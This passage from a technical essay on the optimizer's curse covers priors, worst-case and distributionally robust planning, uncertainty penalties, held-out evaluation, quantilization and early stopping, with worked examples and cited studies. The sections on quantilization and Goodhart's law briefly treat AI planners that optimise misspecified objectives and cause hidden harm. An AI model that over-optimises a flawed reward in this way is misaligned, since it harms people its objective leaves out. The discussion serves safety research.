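He also argues that the system needn't foresee every future problem, as long as it will recognise one when it arises. That helps a planner that can stop and think again, but not one that has already carried out an irreversible plan.

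He objects that the one-half threshold assumes value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If the true function falls steeply when something important runs out, a planner that averages will avoid letting it run out. Suppose a planner divides one unit of resources between two goals with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and only the second is the true goal. If value is proportional to resources, the planner gives everything to the first goal. If value is the square root of resources, so that returns diminish, the planner gives 31% to the second goal, which then reaches 55% of its maximum. With a weight of only 0.1, the true goal would still get about 1% of the resources and reach 11% of its maximum.

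Demski agreed that some further assumption is needed but wasn't sure it should be about resources. He thought extra information of this kind could reduce the problem, and left open whether the problem could be removed entirely this way.

Diminishing returns help with world models too, as long as the relevant model is on the list. A town that considers floods unlikely may still build a low flood wall, because the first metre prevents most of the damage. But a model that isn't on the list has a weight of zero, so the planner spends nothing on preparing for it, however large the losses would be. If T yielded −1,000 in the omitted model instead of −10, the planner would still predict 6, but T's true average would be about −195.

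### A catch-all hypothesis and a longer list

A planner that suspects its list of models is incomplete could reserve some probability for "none of the above". To use that probability in a decision, it also has to assign a value to each plan for the case where none of the listed models is true.

Suppose the planner reserves the correct probability, 0.2, and assumes that every plan then pays −10. It now values T at 2.8 and S at 2. The forecast for T is correct, so the gap is zero, but the planner still chooses T and has a regret of 2.2. A catch-all that treats all plans alike lowers the forecasts without changing the choice. To change the choice, the planner needs a reason to think T is more exposed to the unknown than S. For example, people may have used S for years in many conditions and never tried T.

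The probability reserved for "none of the above" is also hard to update. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "none of the above" doesn't specify one. The planner has to set and revise the reserved probability by judgment.

Broadening the model class is more useful when the planner can guess what kind of pattern is missing. In the treatment example, allowing lines with one bend would solve the problem completely with unlimited data, but may not with limited data. If the planner has 100 random observations, there is a 37% chance that none of them lies above 0.99, where the outcome collapses. The class then contains the true model, but the data give no evidence of the collapse, so the forecast at full strength depends on the prior. Broadening the class can thus replace the problem of a missing model with that of a poorly supported probability. This is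 usually an improvement, because further data can correct the probability.

### Why a good record may not carry over

By comparing past forecasts with results, a planner can discover that its models are missing something, even if it doesn't know what. How well this works depends on which plans are in the record. If the planner has chosen T in ten separate decisions, there is an 89% chance that it has seen at least one loss. If the omitted model were true in only one of every thousand decisions, the chance would be 1%.

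If the planner has only ever chosen S, its record will be perfect, because it predicted 5 each time and got 5. Suppose a faster computer then lets it search more widely and find T, for which it predicts 6. The record contains no predictions of 6, so it can't show whether such predictions come true. More generally, calibration at the levels of predicted value a planner has already reached is not direct evidence of calibration at a new level.

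Extreme new plans are also the most likely to differ from old ones in other ways. The model's data mostly describe past choices, which came from a narrower search or from people who stayed with what they knew. Demski makes a related point about calibrated learning, which guarantees only that forecasts will become right eventually, so they may still be wrong for values the planner has rarely met. Bastani and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the statistical side, since the usual checks measure average accuracy while the search leads to the places where errors remain.

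### Whether the remedy assumes the missing knowledge

Chris Smith, who worked on the main cost-effectiveness analyses at the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a more general objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The Bayesian remedy requires a good prior, which depends on knowing how similar plans have turned out. He accepts that the remedy may be excellent for organisations with plenty of past forecasts and measured results, but nobody has measured the results of most charitable projects, and some causes are entirely new.

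He borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple solution that turns out to be harder than the problem. Here, the advice is to adjust the estimates with the right prior, but finding that prior is harder than comparing the projects.

Chris Smith doubts that people have such priors. If asked for the probability that scientists will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime, he might say 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settle on 1 in 1,000. In a calculation, these numbers look the same as the probability of heads in a coin toss, although changing them a hundredfold could reverse the decision. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had suggested using intuition as a prior and stating it openly. Smith thinks this is sensible, but he considers it ordinary critical thinking and sees no benefit in calling it Bayesian.

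One reply, which he attributes to the researcher Nate Soares, is that people have to turn any uncertainty into a probability before they can act on it. This seems too strong. Someone who prefers S to T acts as if the omitted model has a probability above 1/16, but doesn't need to decide whether it is 10% or 40%. Often a planner only has to judge whether the probability is above or below a threshold.

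It is also hard to avoid using a prior, because taking estimates at face value amounts to using one of unlimited width. Even a rough prior usually does better.

Chris Smith's suggestions include being sceptical of models outside their tested range and favouring projects that look good under several different models. His example of such a project is insecticide-treated bed nets, which have support from randomised trials, national malaria figures and separate evidence on each step by which nets prevent deaths.

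Requiring agreement between models doesn't avoid the curse either. Suppose there are five models, and each wrongly approves a worthless plan 30% of the time, independently of the others. Any one worthless plan has only a 3% chance of approval from at least four models, but among 100 such plans, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be approved by that many. If models share an error, they will approve the same bad plan, as every listed model does with T.

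These replies deal better with the difficulty of finding a prior than with the possibility that a model has been omitted, because a rough prior can be nearly right about how much plans of a familiar kind differ but can't include a danger that nobody has thought of.

Chris Smith also recommends testing, by funding projects whose results are visible soon. A small trial of T before the full decision would be valuable if it reveals whether the omitted model is true. The planner could choose T when the trial goes well and S when it doesn't, and earn $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 5 = 5.8$ on average, not counting the trial's own cost and results. But a planner that trusts its list would see no reason to pay for the trial, because every model on the list predicts that it will go well.

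## Pessimism, independent evaluation and limited search

A planner without a reliable prior can still guard against overestimating the plan it chooses. It can judge each plan by the model least favorable to that plan, test the chosen plan on data not used to choose it, or settle for less than the highest-scoring plan. Each approach requires some assumption other than a correct prior, and the approaches differ in how well they work when the true model is not among the planner's candidates.

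### Planning for the least favorable model

A worst-case planner uses the maximin rule, picking the plan with the highest worst-case value over a set of models. In the toy case, every specialist is worth 0 under three of the four models. The planner therefore takes the safe plan, predicts 5 and gets 5.

Let $M_0$ be the set of models and $m^*$ the true one. If $M_0$ contains $m^*$, then

$$\hat v(a) = \min_{m \in M_0} V(a,m) \;\le\; V(a,m^*) = v(a)$$

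for every plan at once. The forecast can't be too high, whichever plan the search picks and however many plans it compares.

The same inequality limits regret. The chosen plan has the highest worst-case value, so its true value is at least the worst-case value of the truly best plan. The planner therefore loses at most the amount by which it underrates the best plan, and its errors about other plans don't affect this limit.

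Uehara and Sun use this argument for planning from fixed records. Their algorithm CPPO keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one and plans for the worst of these. With $N$ observations, its regret relative to a given policy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{c}{(1-\alpha)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa \,\ln(c'|M|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are constants, $\alpha$ is the discount factor, $|M|$ is the number of candidate models, and $\kappa$ is large if the records rarely cover the situations that would arise under the policy. Going from a thousand models to a million raises the bound by at most about 41%, and the number of policies doesn't appear in it. The proof assumes that the true model is one of the candidates.

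A large set leads to worse plans when some of its models are very unlikely. Suppose the data raise the probability of model 1 to 0.97 and leave 0.01 for each of the others. Specialist 1 is worth 9.7 on average, but a planner that keeps all four models still values it at 0, so it takes the safe plan and gives up 4.7 on average. If it drops the three unlikely models, it takes specialist 1 and predicts 10 but gets 9.7 on average, so its prediction is again 0.3 too high on average.

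Simeone proves that if the planner's set of models contains the true one with a given probability, such as 90%, the planner gets at least what it predicted with at least that probability. This limits how often the result falls short of the prediction, but not the average gap between them. For example, when model 1 has a probability of 0.7, a set containing only that model is enough for a 70% guarantee, but the average gap is 3, the same as for the single-model planner.

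Worst-case planning fails, as averaging does, when a possible model is left off the list. Plan T from the previous section yields 6 under every listed model, so a worst-case planner values it at 6 and chooses it, but gets 2.8 on average.

### Sets of probabilities

A planner can also keep a set of probability distributions over the models, which Simeone calls a *credal set*, and judge each plan by its lowest average value across that set. Suppose the planner in the toy case thinks that the probability of model 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Specialist 1 is then worth between 4 and 7 on average, so the planner takes the safe plan, which is worth 5. It gives up 2 on average if the right probability is 0.7. If the right probability is 0.4, it avoids the gap of 3 between estimated and true value, and the regret of 1, that would have come from trusting 0.7. With a range of 0.6 to 0.7, it would have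 taken the specialist, which a planner that looks only at the worst model would never do.

*Distributionally robust optimisation* applies this idea to the outcomes themselves. The planner has a sample of past outcomes and values each plan by its worst average result over all distributions close to the observed frequencies. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) asked which method makes the least pessimistic forecasts while keeping disappointment rare. Like Simeone, they measured disappointment by the probability of a shortfall. They required this probability to fall like $e^{-rN}$ as the number of observations $N$ grows, for a rate $r$ that the planner sets and whatever the true distribution.

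They proved that only one method is best by this standard, and that it is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, although they had not required the answer to take that form. If $\hat p_i$ is the observed frequency of outcome $i$, the planner should consider every distribution $p$ that satisfies

$$\sum_i \hat p_i \ln\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i} \le r.$$

The left side is the *relative entropy*, which measures how surprising the observed frequencies would be if $p$ were true. If a plan has succeeded in 70 of 100 trials and $r$ is 0.02, the forecast is about 60%, the lowest success rate that satisfies the condition.

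For small $r$, the discount is roughly proportional to $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of the plan's results in the data. For a fixed $r$, the discount doesn't shrink as the data grow, because it is meant to make disappointment exponentially rarer. If a fixed small chance of disappointment is acceptable, the planner could lower $r$ as it collects more data.

The order of the two distributions in the formula determines whether the planner accounts for dangers that haven't appeared yet. Suppose T has yielded 6 every time, but the planner lists −10 as a possible outcome. With $r = 0.02$, the set includes distributions that give −10 a probability of up to 2%, which lowers the value of T to 5.7. With $r$ above about 0.065, the planner prefers S, which yields 5. Van Parys and colleagues note that most earlier work with relative entropy used the opposite order, which gives no weight to outcomes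 missing from the sample. Neither order accounts for outcomes that the planner hasn't listed, or for differences between the conditions that produced the data and those the planner will face.

Sutter (2020), in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization*, extends the result to a broader class of data-generating processes and finds that the process determines the shape of the best set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021) treats low actual cost and rare disappointment as directly competing goals.

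### Penalties for uncertainty

A softer form of pessimism lowers each estimate by a multiple of its standard error. This can improve the choice as well as the forecast. In the raffle with a book worth 10 and a hundred widgets worth 1, the winner took a widget 68% of the time because the estimates of the widgets were less accurate. If the winner subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, it takes a widget about 1% of the time, and its regret falls from 6.2 to about 0.1. However, it now values the book at 8 on average, which is 2 too low.

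The same penalty would often make the winner pass up a good prize that is hard to judge. If the only alternative to the book were a widget worth 15, the winner would choose the book 60% of the time with the penalty and 11% of the time without it.

When all the estimates are equally accurate, the penalty lowers every forecast by the same amount and leaves the choice unchanged. The penalty also has to grow with the number of plans compared. With ten equally good plans and independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, subtracting $2\sigma$ makes the chosen plan's forecast too low by $0.46\sigma$ on average. With 1,000 plans, the same penalty leaves it too high by $1.24\sigma$ on average. Subtracting $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ would keep the forecast from being too high on average for any number of plans $n$.

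Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, measured how such penalties affect regret. For each possible action, such as a robot arm pushing a block, their planners use a model to generate a video of what would happen, then score the action by the result in the video. The recorded clips mostly show a default action, and the researchers varied the share that show other actions. Regret is scaled so that the best available action has a regret of 0 and a random action has an average regret of 1.

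When 5% of the clips showed other actions, a planner with a single-model penalty had a regret of 0.28, compared with 0.26 for the standard planner. When 25% did, the regrets were 0.15 and 0.13. A lower bound based on ten models did slightly better than the penalty, with regrets of 0.24 and 0.13. The standard planner already favored actions that were common in the records, so these results show only that an additional penalty brought little benefit, not that caution is useless. Ni and colleagues likewise found that small penalties hardly changed NEUBAY's average score.

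### Testing the chosen plan on other data

The simplest independent check is to split the data, choose a plan with one part and estimate its value with the other. Errors in the second part did not influence the choice, so they are as likely to lower the chosen plan's estimate as to raise it. The second estimate is therefore right on average, however many plans were compared, and it doesn't require a prior.

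Reserving data for evaluation leaves less for choosing a plan. In the earlier example with ten plans and noisy estimates, the chosen plan was worth 0.69 on average. If the planner uses only half the data to choose, the error variance doubles from 4 to 8 and the chosen plan is worth 0.51 on average. The forecast from the other half also averages 0.51, but its standard error is 2.8, so it is of little use for judging any single decision. If the planner rejects plans that test badly and keeps trying others on the same data, the test becomes part of the search and the optimizer's curse applies again.

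*Cross-validation* repeats the data split several times so that every observation is used both to choose plans and to evaluate them. With a few large batches, it tends to underestimate the value of the final plan, which is chosen using all the data. Leaving out one observation at a time nearly removes this bias, but requires a new optimisation for every observation.

The check has to use actual outcomes of the chosen plan. Held-out results for T would average 2.8, which would show that a model had been omitted. Refitting the listed models to the held-out data would only reproduce the forecast of 6, as with the straight lines in the previous section.

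### A correction by formula

Garud Iyengar, Henry Lam and Tianyu Wang avoid splitting the data by calculating the bias directly. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, the planner uses $n$ observations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ to estimate a parameter $\theta$, which determines its plan. If $h(\theta;\xi)$ is the plan's cost when the outcome is $\xi$, the uncorrected forecast is the average cost over the same observations.

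The correction starts from the fact that each observation influences the estimate $\hat\theta$. The *influence function*, $\mathrm{IF}(\xi_i)$, is the rate at which $\hat\theta$ moves when observation $i$ gets more weight. The gradient $\nabla_\theta h(\hat\theta;\xi_i)$ shows how that movement changes the cost calculated for the same observation. Their product measures how much the observation flatters the plan that it helped to choose. Effects of one observation on the cost of another cancel on average, because the observations are independent. The corrected forecast is

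$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(\hat\theta;\xi_i) \;-\; \frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\theta h(\hat\theta;\xi_i)^{\top}\,\mathrm{IF}(\xi_i).$$

Suppose a shop sets its stock level $\theta$ before it knows demand $\xi$, and its cost is $(\xi-\theta)^2$. Demand has a variance of 100, and the shop has ten days of demand data. The stock level that would have minimized total cost over those ten days is the average demand on those days.

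1. On the ten days, this level has an average cost of 90, because the shop fitted it to them.
2. On new days it costs 110 on average, so the forecast is too low by 20. The best possible level would cost 100, so half of this gap is inflation and half is regret.
3. The influence of each day is $\xi_i-\hat\theta$ and the gradient is $-2(\xi_i-\hat\theta)$. Their product averages −180, so the formula adds 18 to the forecast.

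The corrected forecast is 108. The remaining error of 2 comes from terms that shrink faster than $1/n$, which the formula omits. The shop still sets the same stock level, so its regret is still 10.

The formula requires independent observations from the conditions the plan will face, enough data for the approximation to be accurate, and a cost that varies smoothly with the parameter, apart from a few kinks. It doesn't directly cover a choice from a short list of unrelated plans, and linear problems need smoothing first. But the candidate models don't have to include the true one, because the formula starts from observed costs instead of the model's own predictions. Iyengar, Lam and Wang also derive a version that starts from the model's predictions and is valid only if the candidates include the true model. The difference between the two versions' forecasts estimates how much misspecification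 affects the plan's cost.

A better forecast can also improve the choice if the planner uses it to compare methods. In a test with 40 assets and 100 observations, the correction formula was used to decide how pessimistic a distributionally robust planner should be. The uncorrected averages understated the cost and cross-validation with five batches overstated it, but the formula tracked the true cost closely enough to find the best setting.

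### Deciding whether to trust the planner

Kim and colleagues use held-out data to decide whether to act on a model at all. Their certificate, part of a method called CURE, compares the planner with the policy of always taking some fixed action $b$:

$$\mathrm{Cert}_b = \big(\text{predicted advantage over } b\big) \;-\; \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi\rVert.$$

$\hat\varepsilon$ is the model's typical error on held-out clips, excluding any error common to all actions. The weight $\hat\alpha_\pi$ is the probability that the planner takes an action divided by the probability of that action in the records, and $\hat\alpha_b$ is the same ratio for a policy that always takes $b$. The double bars denote the root mean square over the recorded data. The model passes if the certificate is above $-\tau$ for every fixed action, where $\tau$ is a tolerance.

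Suppose there are only two actions, the planner always takes the second, and the model's error is 0.1. If the records contain both actions equally often, the model has to predict an advantage of more than 0.20 to show that the planner beats always taking the first action. This threshold rises to 0.33 if the second action makes up 10% of the records, and to 1.0 if it makes up 1%. A planner that finds a high score in a poorly recorded region therefore needs a larger predicted advantage.

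In a simulated block-pushing task, Kim and colleagues applied a version of the test to single decisions. The 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. The 22% whose video had the best picture quality by one standard measure had a higher regret than the others, 0.49 against 0.26, so realistic video was not a substitute for the test.

When the test fails for lack of data, CURE collects new clips of the poorly recorded actions. When only 0.5% of the original clips in this task showed an action other than the default, 300 of these new clips reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Another 300 clips from the original source would have reduced it only to 0.38.

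The underlying bound holds even if the model or prior is wrong, provided that future scenes resemble the recorded ones and each action's effects can be determined from the records. Beating every fixed action is also a modest standard, because a policy that adapts to each scene could be much better than all of them. The test for single decisions is stricter, but it compares the planner only with actions that the records cover well enough.

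### Accepting a good plan

*Quantilization* limits the search itself. The planner starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those competent people would choose, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ by predicted value. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in the post *New paper* (2015). She was concerned about a planner whose objective leaves something out, such as one that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

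The definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives each plan above the cut-off $1/q$ times its trusted probability, and shares out what remains among plans exactly at the cut-off. If $p_0(a)$ is the trusted probability of plan $a$ and $Q(a)$ the planner's, then $Q(a)\le p_0(a)/q$. For any hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_a p_0(a)\,c(a).$$

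A planner that picks at random from the top tenth of a trusted distribution of plans causes, on average, at most ten times the hidden harm of a plan drawn from the whole distribution, even with no information about which plans cause that harm.

The hundred plans in the previous section show the effect. Fifty are worth 5 each and fifty are worth 2.8 each, but the planner values five of the plans worth 2.8 at 6 each. The table is for a trusted distribution that gives all hundred plans the same probability.

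| Fraction $q$ | Predicted value | True value | Gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (top scores only) | 6.00 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.10 | 5.50 | 3.90 | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | 5.10 | 4.78 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 (no search) | 4.06 | 3.90 | 0.16 | 1.10 |

Here the gap always equals the bound, 0.16 divided by $q$. Regret is lowest with an intermediate amount of search, because a planner that doesn't search at all also picks plans with low estimated values.

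According to *when to use quantilization*, quantilization gives the best guaranteed value when unmodelled effects can only do harm. The reasoning is that people may forget to describe some failures but rarely cause them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple, but asks where a trusted distribution would come from. The guarantee is weak if people choose dangerous plans fairly often. It also weakens if the planner quantilizes each step separately. With $q=0.1$ and ten steps, some sequences can become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the planner should quantilize over whole sequences.

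*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses scepticism about weaker optimisation as a safety measure for AI, because weakening optimisation restricts planning everywhere and so greatly reduces performance. It is more favourable to limiting the planning horizon.

Another way to limit the search is to stop it early. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study planners that have a correct model of the world but a slightly wrong reward function. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the planner optimized the wrong one harder. Their stopping rule assumes a limit on how much the two reward functions differ. It stops the search when the wrong reward improves so slowly, relative to the change in behavior, that the true reward could start to fall under that assumption.

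Stopping the search early prevented the decline in every experiment and gives the best worst-case result along the search path. But it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the search often stopped while the true reward was still rising. The guarantee fails if the assumed limit is too small.

### Limits that act like a prior

Some limits on planning turn out to be changes to the model. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, compare a uniform prior, a shorter horizon and random actions. They show that each is equivalent to planning with a blend

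$$(1-\epsilon)\hat P + \epsilon P_0,$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimated matrix of transition probabilities. The three methods differ in $P_0$:

- For a uniform prior, $P_0$ makes every next state equally likely. The weight $\epsilon$ is the prior's share of the total evidence, so a prior worth 10 observations has a weight of 0.25 alongside 30 real ones. The blend has the same weight everywhere only if the data cover every state equally.
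- For a shorter horizon, $P_0$ is a matrix of zeros, as if the process might end at any step. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 gives $\epsilon = 0.09/0.99$, or about 0.09.
- For random actions, $P_0$ is the average of the estimated matrices for all the actions. Unlike the other two, it comes from the data, so it contains some of the same errors.

The first two lead to the same policy when $\epsilon$ is the same and the data cover all states and actions equally. A jump to a random state adds the same future value whatever the planner does, so it changes the forecast but not the choice of action. Two planners that behave identically can therefore have different gaps.

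A shorter horizon therefore acts as an implicit prior. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 is like adding a uniform prior worth a tenth of the data for each action in each state, or 1 imaginary observation where the planner has 10 real ones and 100 where it has 1,000. This is odd because a prior should matter most where data are scarce.

Rathnam and colleagues expected a uniform prior to suit worlds in which most states are connected, a shorter horizon to suit choices between near and distant rewards, and random actions to suit worlds with a catastrophe to avoid. Simulations with randomly collected data supported these expectations, though only weakly for the uniform prior. When more of the data came from the best policy, the ranking of the methods reversed in the world with a catastrophe, and none of them helped with the choice between near and distant rewards.

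### What takes the place of a correct prior

Averaging over the models needs the right probabilities and a list that contains the truth. The other approaches replace these assumptions as follows.

| Approach | What it relies on instead | Forecast | Choice | If the true model isn't listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | A set that contains the truth | Never too high | Gives up more value as the set grows | The forecast can be too high |
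| Independent evaluation | Separate outcomes of the chosen plan, or a valid formula for the bias | Right on average, or nearly so | No better unless the planner acts on the result | Still works |
| Quantilization | A trusted distribution with low hidden costs | Too high by a limited amount | Often misses rare good plans | Still works |

Worst-case planning doesn't require probabilities for the possible models, but it still requires a complete set of them. Independent evaluation requires neither, but it relies on evidence about the chosen plan, which a planner can't get if nobody has tried the plan. Quantilization also requires neither, but it relies on confidence in the people or process that supplied the plans, and that confidence has to come from experience too.
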